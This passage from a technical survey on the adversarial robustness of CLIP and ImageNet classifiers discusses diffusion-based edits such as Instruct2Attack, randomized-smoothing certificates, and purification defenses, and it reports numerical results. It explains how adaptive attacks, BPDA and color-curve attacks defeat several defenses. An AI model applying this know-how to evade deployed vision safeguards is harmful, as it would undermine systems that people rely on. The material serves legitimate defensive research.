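The robust Swin-L kept 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but 5.0% under Instruct2Attack, slightly less than the ordinary Swin-L kept under Instruct2Attack. Nine of the ten robust classifiers did worse than their ordinary counterparts under that attack. The exception was another robust ResNet-50, which kept 2.5% while its ordinary counterpart kept 2.1%.

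But the same table shows that pixel-bounded training can also help against changes beyond its budget. All ten robust classifiers did much better than the ordinary ones against fog, snow and warping. The robust Swin-L was about as accurate under these attacks as under AutoAttack, although warping can exceed AutoAttack's pixel budget many times over. Against color changes, five of the robust classifiers beat their ordinary versions, including all four that use ConvNeXt, a more recent network design. The other five, including all the ResNets, did worse. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shifts had also defeated a pixel-robust network, so color seems to be a weak point for at least some robust models.

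Liu and colleagues' Instruct2Attack images also transferred better among robust classifiers than among ordinary ones. When they built the images on one robust model and tested them on the others, average accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 57.2% among ordinary models. The warping attack transferred less well among robust models, with accuracy of 60.8% against 54.7% among ordinary ones. The robust models' lower accuracy on clean photos must explain part of the difference with Instruct2Attack, but it can't explain why warping has the opposite result.

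### Why fog and warping differ from a full edit

Liu and colleagues attribute the robust models' slightly lower scores to Instruct2Attack's pictures resembling natural images, on which robust training reduces accuracy. This is compatible with the results for Swin-L, where robust training lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on unaltered photos and 3.4 under the attack. But it explains only the gap between two very low scores, not why training that adds more than 50 points against fog adds nothing against the edit.

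The way the attacks alter a photo may matter more. A layer of fog or snow leaves the original object underneath it, and warping moves the object's outline a short distance. These attacks probably succeed through fine patterns that ordinary networks are very sensitive to, and pixel-bounded training reduces that sensitivity. Instruct2Attack redraws the whole picture, and can change the texture of an animal's fur or the shape of a car's hood as long as the LPIPS distance stays below 0.3. A network that is less sensitive to fine patterns still has to rely on shapes and textures like these, which the attack can change directly.

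This fits the ablation from the same experiments, in which adding snow without tuned weights hardly lowered accuracy. The robust models may handle a snowy scene well, but they fail when an optimizer controls how the diffusion model draws it.

Some of the attack's successes may be invalid. If a robust network ignores faint patterns, the optimizer has to change the object visibly to fool it, and visible changes are the most likely to turn the object into something else. In that case, the robust Swin-L's true accuracy is higher than 5.0%, and the correction may be larger than for the ordinary model. Raising that accuracy anywhere near 60% would take many invalid images, but far fewer could reverse the small difference between the two models.

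It is also uncertain how far this carries over to CLIP, because the ImageNet classifiers learned a fixed set of 1,000 classes, whereas TeCoA and FARE briefly fine-tune an encoder that has already seen 400 million captioned images. Robust CLIP may well resist fog layers and warping as the classifiers do, and for the same reason. But it failed against patches, and the classifiers failed against redrawn pictures. Both failures suggest that robust CLIP will have little resistance to an attacker who can replace the features it still relies on.

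No published work appears to have run Instruct2Attack or a similar diffusion edit on a TeCoA or FARE encoder. The experiment would need no new method, because both encoders are fine-tuned copies of CLIP's image encoder and work with the same text vectors. A researcher could swap their weights into the attack, repeat the search against each encoder, and have people label the edited images.

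## What does a robustness certificate for CLIP guarantee?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of the original. It covers every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented. For CLIP, however, the distance is tiny. A certificate considered good in this field covers repainting one pixel of a red car green, but not two. Other certificates cover large changes in brightness or rotation, but nobody seems to have published one for CLIP, and edits made with a diffusion model lack several properties that such a proof needs.

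### Voting over noisy copies

Fine-tuning methods such as TeCoA and FARE raise accuracy under the attacks that researchers try, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. With f for the original classifier and g for the smoothed one,

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

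The noise η changes each color value independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Color values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is half the range from black to white.

The main theorem comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose that f gives the noisy copies label A with a probability of at least $p_A$, and any other label with a probability of at most $p_B$. Then g returns A for every changed image x + δ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

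$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the L2 length of the change, the quantity that an L2 budget limits, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If 90% of the noisy copies get the label "dog", no other label gets more than 5%, and σ is 0.5, then

$$R = 0.25\,(1.28+1.64)\approx 0.73.$$

In practice, programs usually skip the runner-up and set $p_B = 1-p_A$. The formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which gives 0.64 in this example.

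*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains the idea simply: a small change to an image can change f's label, but it hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around the image. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the cloud "dog", the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length $\|\delta\|_2$, it still gives "dog" a share of

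$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which drops to one half when the length reaches 0.64. Every other classifier does at least as well.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so someone who runs CLIP once on each picture gets no protection from it. It is also statistical, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Programs estimate a lower bound from a sample, often of 100,000 copies, with a small chance of error, such as 0.1%. A constant label can still be wrong, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of images whose label is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

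### How far a radius of 1.0 reaches

Adding 0.1 to each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 color image makes the picture slightly brighter, and the L2 length of that change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528\times 0.1^2}\approx 38.8.$$

A certificate with a radius of 1.0 covers a uniform shift of at most 1/388 in pixel values. That is 0.66 of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store (1/255).

The same radius is too small to cover even the usual pixel attacks. Changing every value by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.5, and changing every value by 4/255 gives 6.1. The hue rotation from earlier, which turns a red car pixel green, has a length of 0.89 for one pixel and 1.25 for two. When Natural Color Fool recolored whole ImageNet photos, the typical error was 47 levels per value, which gives a length of about 72.

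The certificate states only that the label is constant within 1.0 of the original image, so it remains true even if an edited image 38.8 away gets a different label. A model can therefore have high certified accuracy and still fail on nearly every recolored photo. The label may also stay the same beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues prove only that, for any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its label.

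Adding noise increases the certified radius, but a radius of 38.8 would take too much noise. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote certifies at most about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 10. That is ten times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize anything through it. For many photos, such a certificate would also be undesirable, because the classifier would have to give the same label to pictures of different objects. If an object fills 5% of the frame, replacing it might change its color values by 0.4 on average, an L2 distance of about 35, which is within the certified radius.

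### Smoothing CLIP

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so f can be CLIP with a fixed list of prompts. But CLIP learned from clean pictures and handles heavy noise poorly. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, smoothed CLIP ViT-B/32 directly and certified only 9.8% of ImageNet photos at a radius of 0.5 and 1.2% at 1.0.

Choi and colleagues remove the noise before the image reaches CLIP. Their denoiser is part of a text-to-image diffusion model that, unlike Stable Diffusion, works directly on pixels, which is where the noise is. To adapt the system without real photos, they use the text-to-image model to generate a few images from the class names, then fine-tune first the denoiser and then CLIP on these images. The proof still holds because it applies to any base classifier, including the denoiser and CLIP combined.

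In the table, "attacked" means accuracy under the attacks the researchers ran, and "certified" means the accuracy the theorem guarantees. The eight datasets include photos of food, pets, flowers and cars.

| Method | L2 radius | Eight datasets, attacked (%) | Eight datasets, certified (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) | ImageNet, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.5 | 4.0 | – | 1.4 | – |
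| CLIP, smoothed directly | 0.5 | 24.7 | – | 16.8 | 9.8 |
| TeCoA | 0.5 | 36.8 | – | 26.0 | – |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.5 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 34.2 |
| CLIP | 1.0 | 1.5 | – | 0.2 | – |
| CLIP, smoothed directly | 1.0 | 7.4 | – | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| TeCoA | 1.0 | 16.1 | – | 12.3 | – |
| Choi and colleagues | 1.0 | 45.0 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 20.6 |

The true robust accuracy of Choi and colleagues' system on ImageNet at 0.5 should lie between 34.2%, the certified figure, and 42.6%, the figure measured under attack. The certified figure may be too low because the proof assumes the worst possible classifier, and the attacked figure may be too high because a better attack could lower it. Even the certified figure is well above TeCoA's accuracy under attack. Most of the gain comes from the denoiser, since certified accuracy was already 29.6% before any adaptation. On satellite images, it was only 11.0%.

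### When the user changes the prompts

A certificate for CLIP holds for one list of prompts. If the user adds a class or rewords a prompt, the votes may change. Repeating the whole procedure is slow. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports about 67 seconds per image for 100,000 noisy copies with CLIP RN50.

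Open Vocabulary Certification stores the vectors of the noisy copies, which don't depend on the prompts because CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. For a new list of prompts, it encodes the new prompts, compares them with the stored vectors and counts the votes again. This takes 1.44 seconds and gives exactly the same certificate as encoding the noisy copies again. The stored vectors take up about 205 megabytes per image.

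A faster version stores only the mean and covariance of the vectors and draws new ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. It needs 8.4 megabytes and is about 137 times as fast as the full procedure. However, its radius is estimated rather than proven, because the real vectors may not follow a normal distribution. The estimate was sometimes too large until Nirala and colleagues lowered $p_A$ by 1% as a safety margin.

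Nirala and colleagues also tried to reuse the certificate of a similarly worded prompt. This worked less well, because prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.98 could still give very different values of $p_A$.

The certified radii apply to the image after CLIP's preprocessing, which resizes the picture and divides each color value by about 0.27. A radius of 1.0 is therefore only about 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each color value by less than a fifth of one 8-bit level. Nirala and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's certificates are very limited when measured on the original image.

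### Certifying the image vector

The newest certificate applies to CLIP's image vector instead of its label. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the image vectors of the noisy copies. They then prove a lower limit on the cosine between the average vector $\hat\phi(x')$ of an attacked image and the original vector φ(x) of the clean one. For attacks of L2 length up to r,

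$$\cos\big(\hat\phi(x'),\phi(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)-1,\qquad S=\tfrac12(1+\bar c),$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine between the clean vector and the vectors of its noisy copies. To raise $\bar c$, Xia and colleagues place a trained denoiser in front of CLIP and a small correcting network behind it. CLIP itself stays unchanged.

To get from the vector to the label, they calculate how far the vector can turn before a different prompt wins. Let $a_y$ and $a_k$ be the image's cosines with the winning prompt and a rival, and ρ the cosine between the two prompts. The label is safe from that rival as long as the attacked vector's cosine with the clean one stays above

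$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The earlier picture has a cosine of 0.27 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat". If the two prompts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, γ is 0.999, an angle of about 2.6 degrees. The method can't certify the "dog" label at any radius unless the noisy copies' vectors have an average cosine above 0.999 with the clean picture's vector.

Xia and colleagues report certified accuracy of 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at a radius of 1.0 for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet. This test had only 50 classes and used a classification layer trained on labeled photos, so it wasn't zero-shot and isn't comparable to Choi and colleagues' results. Their COCO test is a closer guide to zero-shot labeling, because CLIP had to match each photo to its caption by cosine similarity alone. Accuracy on COCO was 56.1% without smoothing. At the middle noise level, σ = 0.25,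 certified accuracy was 19.6% at a radius of 0.125 and 10.8% at a radius of 0.25.

Even these figures are surprisingly high. At the same noise level, Xia and colleagues' certificates for the vectors alone imply that only about 2% of their ImageNet photos had an average cosine above 0.97. The result needs confirmation, but if it holds, either noise changes the vectors of COCO photos much less than those of ImageNet photos, or the correct captions score unusually far above the others.

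Other recent work addresses different threats or models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies a CLIP classifier that learns from a few labeled examples, against an attacker who tampers with those examples rather than the test image. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which learns text prompts that keep medical vision-language models accurate on noisy images.

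### Certificates for brightness and rotation

Smoothing can also cover large changes if it adds noise to an edit's settings instead of to the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) writes an edit as a function T(x, α), where x is the image and α is a setting such as a brightness shift or an angle. Its smoothed classifier applies T to the image many times with random values of α, labels each result, and returns the most common label.

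Brightness is the easiest case, because adding b₁ to every pixel value and then b₂ is the same as adding b₁ + b₂ once. If an attacker brightens a photo, the classifier's random copies are copies of the original with all their brightness settings shifted by the same amount, so the earlier theorem applies with brightness in place of L2 distance. Li and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.4, so certifying every shift up to 0.4 requires a majority of $p_A = \Phi(1)$, or about 84%. A shift of 0.4 has an L2 length of 155, but the proof can cover it because all the permitted images lie on a single line.

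Rotation is harder, because a computer has to blend neighboring pixels when it turns a photo. Turning a photo by 15 degrees twice therefore gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30 degrees once. Li and colleagues solve this with ordinary pixel certificates. They rotate the photo to many closely spaced angles, certify a small L2 radius around each result, and prove that every angle in between gives a photo within one of those radii.

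On ImageNet, they compared their certified accuracy with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under attacks that searched for the worst setting:

| Change | Certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary classifier, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 46.2 |
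| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 49.8 |

The certificates are strong for brightness, contrast and blur. For rotation and scaling, the ordinary classifier was more accurate under attack than the certified one was guaranteed to be. Smoothing for these two changes also sharply lowered accuracy on unattacked images, from 74.4% to 46.2% in the case of rotation.

Each proof depends on the exact formula for the edit, so the defender has to choose the formula and its range in advance. Even the brightness certificate doesn't account for the fact that real image files cut off any value above white. Protection against other changes is modest. Li and colleagues tested a model built for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts on photos with severe fog, snow, frost and other damage. It classified 21.9% of them correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary model and 25.7% for one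 trained with AugMix, which offers no certificate.

There seems to be no certificate of this kind for CLIP's zero-shot labels, although the brightness version would be easy to try. A researcher could run CLIP on thousands of randomly brightened copies of a photo, count the votes, and store the image vectors to reuse with new prompts. A hue certificate would be even easier. If the random hue shifts cover the whole color wheel evenly, a photo and a hue-rotated version of it produce the same set of copies, apart from rounding, so every rotation gets the same vote. However, the classifier would lose most of the information in color and would probably confuse lemons with limes more often.

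### Why diffusion edits are harder

The nearest precedent for generated edits is *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), which trains a generator to produce a family of changes, each from a latent vector z. Smoothing adds noise to z, generates an image from each noisy latent and counts the classifier's labels for these images. This gives a certified radius in the generator's latent space. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) also certifies in a latent space, using the face generator StyleGAN, whose latent space has directions that correspond to facial attributes.

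An edit with Stable Diffusion has far more freedom. ACA's limit of 0.1 on each of 4,096 latent values permits a change with an L2 length of 6.4. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of 3.8σ, so covering that length needs σ of about 1.7. The latent's own values have a standard deviation of only about 1, so with that much added noise, many of the generated copies would no longer show the original object. Checking a grid of settings, as Li and colleagues do for angles, is also infeasible, because even two settings per value would give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations.

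The defender also receives only the edited picture. Brightness shifts add together, so random shifts of the edited photo match random shifts of the original. Diffusion edits don't combine this way, so the defender would have to recover the attacker's latent by inversion and then prove a limit on the inversion error. Even then, the proof would cover only one generator with one set of prompts and settings, and the attacker could use another. Generating 100,000 copies at two seconds each would also take more than two days per photo.

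A certificate also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted range. That is reasonable for moderate brightness changes, but a range of latents may include pictures in which the fire engine has become a tow truck, so the original label would be wrong.

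## Can an image be cleaned or corrected when CLIP receives it?

Purification processes an image before classification to remove an attack. It can work well against small pixel changes if the attacker doesn't expect it, but there is little evidence that it corrects CLIP's errors on images with large natural changes. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. It helped ImageNet classifiers against one diffusion-based attack but did little against another. An attacker who planned for it caused many more errors. Three newer defenses are specific to CLIP. Two of them were tested against an unrestricted attack that changes an image's color, and CLIP's accuracy was 6.4% with one and 3.7% with the other. This appears to be the only published test of these defenses on an unrestricted attack.

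### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure. It mixes random noise into the received image x′, as in a diffusion model's training, but stops at an early step t\*. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. For ImageNet, t\* is 15% of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, the noise at that step has a standard deviation of about 66 levels out of 255, compared with the 4 levels of a typical pixel attack. The diffusion model learned from natural photos, which don't contain the fine patterns that pixel attacks add, so it seldom reproduces those patterns.

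The amount of noise is a compromise. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the content of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that added noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also prove a limit on the distance between the cleaned image $\hat x$ and the original photo x, which holds with high probability and has the form

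$$\|\hat x-x\|\ \le\ \|x'-x\|+c(t^*),$$

where c grows with the amount of noise. The first term is the size of the attack. It is small for a pixel attack but large for a recolored photo, so for the recolored photo the limit guarantees very little.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. The attacker computed gradients through the whole cleaning process and averaged them over 20 runs, because the noise differs each time. On 512 ImageNet photos with a perturbation limit of 4/255, ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 40.9% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the best ResNet-50 trained against pixel attacks. A small vision transformer with DiffPure kept 43.2%, compared with 35.5%.

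These figures may be too high, because diffusion purification is hard to attack properly. *DiffAttack* (2023), a different method from the latent attack of the same name described earlier, lists three obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the process. An attack built to overcome these obstacles succeeds where standard attacks fail.

### Why a natural-looking edit can survive

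Suppose an attacker repaints a red car blue, and the car covers 10,000 pixels. Noise of 66 levels hides the color of any single pixel, but it averages less than one level over the whole car, while the repainting changed the red and blue values by 160 levels. The noisy picture still shows a blue car, and blue cars are common in photographs, so the diffusion model draws a blue car.

The same argument applies to a new background or a change of weather. Purification makes an image look more like natural images, so it can correct only what is unnatural about it. If CLIP mislabels an unaltered photo, there is nothing to remove. Nie and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that diffusion models are sensitive to color, which leaves DiffPure unable to defend against color-related corruptions.

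DiffPure helps with some changes outside the usual pixel budgets. A CIFAR-10 classifier whose inputs were cleaned by DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy against the warping attack stAdv, while one trained on L-infinity attacks kept 4.8%. DiffPure worked best with more noise than for pixel attacks, which suggests that warping is harder to remove. But stAdv moves pixels only slightly and leaves the object's overall shape in place, so cleaning can easily bring the image close to the original.

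### DiffPure against two diffusion attacks

Liu and colleagues tested DiffPure against Instruct2Attack, which tunes an instruction-following image editor until the label changes. When the attack didn't account for the defense, Swin-L kept 55.2% accuracy with DiffPure, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary Swin-L without it. Many of the errors must therefore have depended on details that noise could remove, even though the edits looked natural. This agrees with the earlier finding that the tuned weights, not the snow or darkness, caused most of the errors.

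Liu and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of the attack on 200 images. Accuracy behind DiffPure fell to 7.0% for ResNet-18 and 20.5% for Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. The two tests used different classifiers, so the gap between 55.2% and 20.5% doesn't measure exactly how much the attacker gained by knowing the defense. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most of DiffPure's benefit depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

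ACA, which alters a photo's noise latent, got past DiffPure without any such preparation. Chen and colleagues report that the classifier behind DiffPure misclassified 63.7% of ACA's images, compared with 15.4% of clean photos. If the clean photos it misclassified all stayed misclassified after the attack, ACA fooled it on about 57% of the rest. The same calculation gives about 56% for ACA's average transfer to nine undefended classifiers, so DiffPure seems to have provided almost no protection.

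The difference between the two attacks may arise because ACA's images transferred well to other classifiers and Instruct2Attack's did not. An edit that exploits one network's peculiarities is likely to fail on a different network and on a slightly redrawn copy of the image, while an edit to features that many networks rely on should survive both. ACA's images may also survive DiffPure because a diffusion model generated them, so they already resemble what such models tend to produce. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and some of ACA's successes may be invalid because the edit changed the object.

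These experiments date from 2023 and used ImageNet classifiers. DiffPure needs no retraining and could clean images in the same way before they reach CLIP's image encoder, but it is slow. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, it took 2.22 seconds per image, more than 6,000 times as long as CLIP.

### CLIPure: correcting the vector

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, avoid most of that cost by leaving the pixels alone. They let CLIP encode the image and then move the resulting vector toward regions where the vectors of ordinary images are more likely to lie. There are two versions:

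- CLIPure-Diff estimates likelihood with a diffusion model from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which generates CLIP image vectors instead of pictures.
- CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine similarity between the image's vector and that of a prompt with no class name, "a photo of a."

In the first results on ImageNet, under attacks with a budget of 4/255, CLIPure-Cos kept 72.6% accuracy and CLIPure-Diff 65.0%, compared with 44.3% for TeCoA. CLIPure-Cos was only 3.7 points less accurate under attack than on clean photos.

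Zhang and colleagues later found that the attack had not been adaptive. Each cleaning step uses a gradient, so an attacker needs a second derivative to differentiate through the step. A software setting left this derivative out, so the attack could not account for how a change to the image would alter the correction.

They repeated the evaluation with Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes random squares of the image within the pixel budget and keeps the changes that worsen the scores. With a budget of 8/255, CLIPure-Cos kept 3.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets, but this fell to 0.1% under white-box backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In BPDA, the attacker runs the image through the real defense, then computes the gradient as if the cleaning step had left its input unchanged. CLIPure-Diff may therefore stop an attacker who can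 only query the system, but not one who has the weights. Even that resistance may come partly from the defense's random noise, which makes the scores fluctuate and can mislead a search that compares them.

The corrected comparison with robust CLIP is unreliable. It puts FARE and TeCoA below 5% on average, gives them identical clean accuracy on all 13 datasets, and shows none of the large losses in clean accuracy that other studies found. Most likely, the test loaded ordinary CLIP weights for both models.

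The formula for CLIPure-Cos shows why it corrects so little. Each step adds a multiple of the empty prompt's vector to the image's vector and rescales the result. The method takes ten very large steps, which swing the vector back and forth and leave it near its original direction. Writing $t_0$ for the empty prompt, the final label is the class with the highest value of

$$\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k))+r\,\cos(\psi(t_0),\psi(t_k)),$$

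where r is the same for every class. The first term is CLIP's ordinary score. The second compares two prompts, so it contains nothing about the object, its color or its background. If a blue car's vector is closest to the wrong prompt, CLIPure-Cos has no information with which to find the right one.

CLIPure-Diff uses a model of what image vectors look like, but nobody appears to have tested it on unrestricted attacks. It would probably leave many natural edits alone because their vectors are not unusual. For example, a photo of a bench in a swimming pool should have much the same vector as other pool photos. An image tuned using CLIP's gradient might have a more unusual vector, which the method could correct.

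### Test-time Counterattacks: leaving a stable spot

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, rely on a different signal. They found that after a pixel attack, a little random noise moves the image's vector less than it would move a clean image's vector. They call this "false stability" and measure it with

$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x'+n)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|\phi(x')\|_2},$$

where n is random noise of up to 4/255. If τ is at least 0.2, the method adds only this noise. Otherwise, it searches for a pixel change of up to 4/255 that moves the vector as far as possible from where it is now, and applies a weighted average of the changes from each step of that search. The method knows what to move away from but has no target to move toward.

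Average accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 2.7% to 39.2% under an attack of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% under an attack of 4/255. But accuracy on clean ImageNet photos fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two search steps, and to 34.0% with the five steps used against the stronger attack.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that the user would alter the image. Xing and colleagues write out an adaptive attack that includes one step of the counterattack in its objective but report no results for it. A stronger attack defeats the method even without that knowledge. In a 2026 comparison that used AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy with the method was 0.6% on general object datasets and even lower on the others.

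There is no clear reason to expect false stability in a photo with a new background. Xing and colleagues observed it in images that an optimizer had pushed toward high loss within a tiny budget. A photo that CLIP simply misclassifies has not been optimized this way, so its vector should respond to noise like any other photo's. A diffusion edit tuned on CLIP's gradient has been optimized, so it may show some false stability, but this is untested. Even when the counterattack runs, it may not produce the right label. The correctly labeled original is only a few pixel levels away after a pixel attack, but it is far outside the counterattack's budget after a repainting. Some small pixel change would still produce the correct label, as with almost any label, but a change in an arbitrary direction is unlikely to do so.

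### Contrastive Spectral Rectification: removing fine detail

The third defense uses spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad areas of color and light, and higher frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that blurring hardly changes the vector of a clean image but greatly changes that of an attacked one. Their method, CSR, works as follows:

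1. Blur the image with a filter that removes the higher frequencies, giving $x_{low}$.
2. Compare the vectors of the two versions. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, leave the image alone.
3. Otherwise, take three steps to find a pixel change δ of up to 4/255 that maximizes

$$\cos\big(\phi(x'+\delta),\phi(x_{low})\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x'+\delta),\phi(x')\big).$$

The first term moves the image toward the blurred version, and the second pushes it away from its present vector, much as Test-time Counterattacks does.

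CSR averaged 58.1% accuracy over 16 datasets under an attack of 1/255 and lost 0.7 points on clean images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its accuracy was 66.4% on general object datasets and 32.6% on specialized ones such as satellite images.

Some of CSR's results are suspiciously good. On a dataset of aircraft models, it labeled 31.2% of attacked images correctly but only 22.7% of clean ones. Nie, Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because attacked images contain information about the decision boundary. An ordinary attack uses the true label to work out which way to push the image, so undoing the push can reveal that label. Their ImageNet results at 4/255 fit this explanation, with 60.3% accuracy against an attack that pushes away from the true label's text and 46.9% against one that pushes toward a chosen wrong label. An attacker who knew about CSR could avoid leaving this information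 in the image, but none of the attack objectives the paper describes includes the correction step.

### A test with color

Nie, Zhang and colleagues also tested CSR on two attacks outside the usual pixel budgets, to find out where its assumption about frequency stops holding. One optimizes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a corner of the picture. The other changes only colors. It gives the red, green and blue channels one curve each, made of 64 pieces, that maps every old value to a new one, and it adjusts the curves over 50 steps. The accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, were:

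| Defense | No attack | Patch | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Test-time Counterattacks | 40.9 | 30.0 | 6.4 |
| CSR | 62.5 | 57.3 | 3.7 |

CSR recovered most of the accuracy lost to the patch, but neither defense helped much against the color change. Blurring barely changes colors, so the blurred image also misleads CLIP, and CSR then pulls the image toward a vector that is also wrong. Neither attack was adaptive, so an attacker who uses color doesn't need to know about the defense.

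Color attacks built on MobileNet had lowered CLIP's accuracy by at most about nine points, which left open whether CLIP resists recoloring or the images simply transferred badly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues optimized the recoloring for undefended CLIP itself, and this removed nearly all of its accuracy. They report no human ratings and no limit on the curves, so it is unclear how the images looked. A sufficiently extreme curve could make an object hard for people to recognize too.

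The frequency analysis also suggests why defenses against pixel attacks have so little effect on color changes. About 90% of the gradient that an attacker follows on CLIP lies in the middle and high frequencies. An attack that used only low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did with 2/255. A pixel-bounded attacker therefore concentrates on fine detail, which is what CSR is designed to detect. An unrestricted attacker isn't held to a small pixel budget and can use low frequencies freely.

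Nobody seems to have tested CSR on new backgrounds, lighting or textures. By the same reasoning, it should do little about backgrounds or lighting, because a wheat field behind a backpack and a soft glow from a lamp both remain visible after blurring. Its effect on textures is less certain. Blurring may remove the stitches that make a backpack look knitted, but it also removes details that help CLIP recognize the object.

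CSR is most likely to help with images from Instruct2Attack, because DiffPure's results suggest that many of the errors these images cause depend on removable detail. If so, CSR could restore some correct labels when the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who did know could include CSR's blurring and three correction steps in the search, as Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack did with DiffPure.

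## Do broader training, more data or larger models help?

Larger models withstand visible changes better than small ones, and training on altered images helps mainly against similar alterations. More data seems to help too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of model size, because models trained on more data are usually larger. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet classifiers or from changes not optimized against the model, so it applies only indirectly to diffusion edits optimized against CLIP.

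### Thirty-six models under visible changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models on ImageNet. Twelve are CLIP models from several organizations, and four belong to SigLIP and SigLIP2, Google's families of CLIP-like models. The test covers six kinds of change, with no limit on pixel values:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
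- a half-transparent pattern of circles, modeled on hCaptcha's puzzles for keeping out bots, at four opacities;
- half-transparent grids of nested polygons, in seven versions;
- objects cut out of their photos and placed on black or noisy backgrounds;
- noise, blur, weather and digital damage from a standard test set, ImageNet-C;
- drawings, embroidery and other renditions from ImageNet-R.

The success rate is the share of originally correct labels that a model loses. For the last two kinds, Zimmerli and colleagues estimate it from the drop in accuracy. This estimate ran about three points too low where they could check it. Some of the results, in percent, were:

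| Model | Training images | Average of six kinds | Random hue | Strongest circle mask | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 10.3 | 2.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| SigLIP2 So400m | up to 10 billion | 15.6 | 6.3 | 65.9 | 4.0 |
| CLIP EVA02-L/14 | 2 billion | 18.5 | 11.5 | 69.8 | 6.3 |
| SigLIP So400m | up to 10 billion | 18.8 | 8.5 | 71.7 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 26.5 | 17.0 | 78.2 | 11.0 |
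| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 42.8 | 27.5 | 95.3 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 47.5 | 14.6 | 99.6 | 56.5 |

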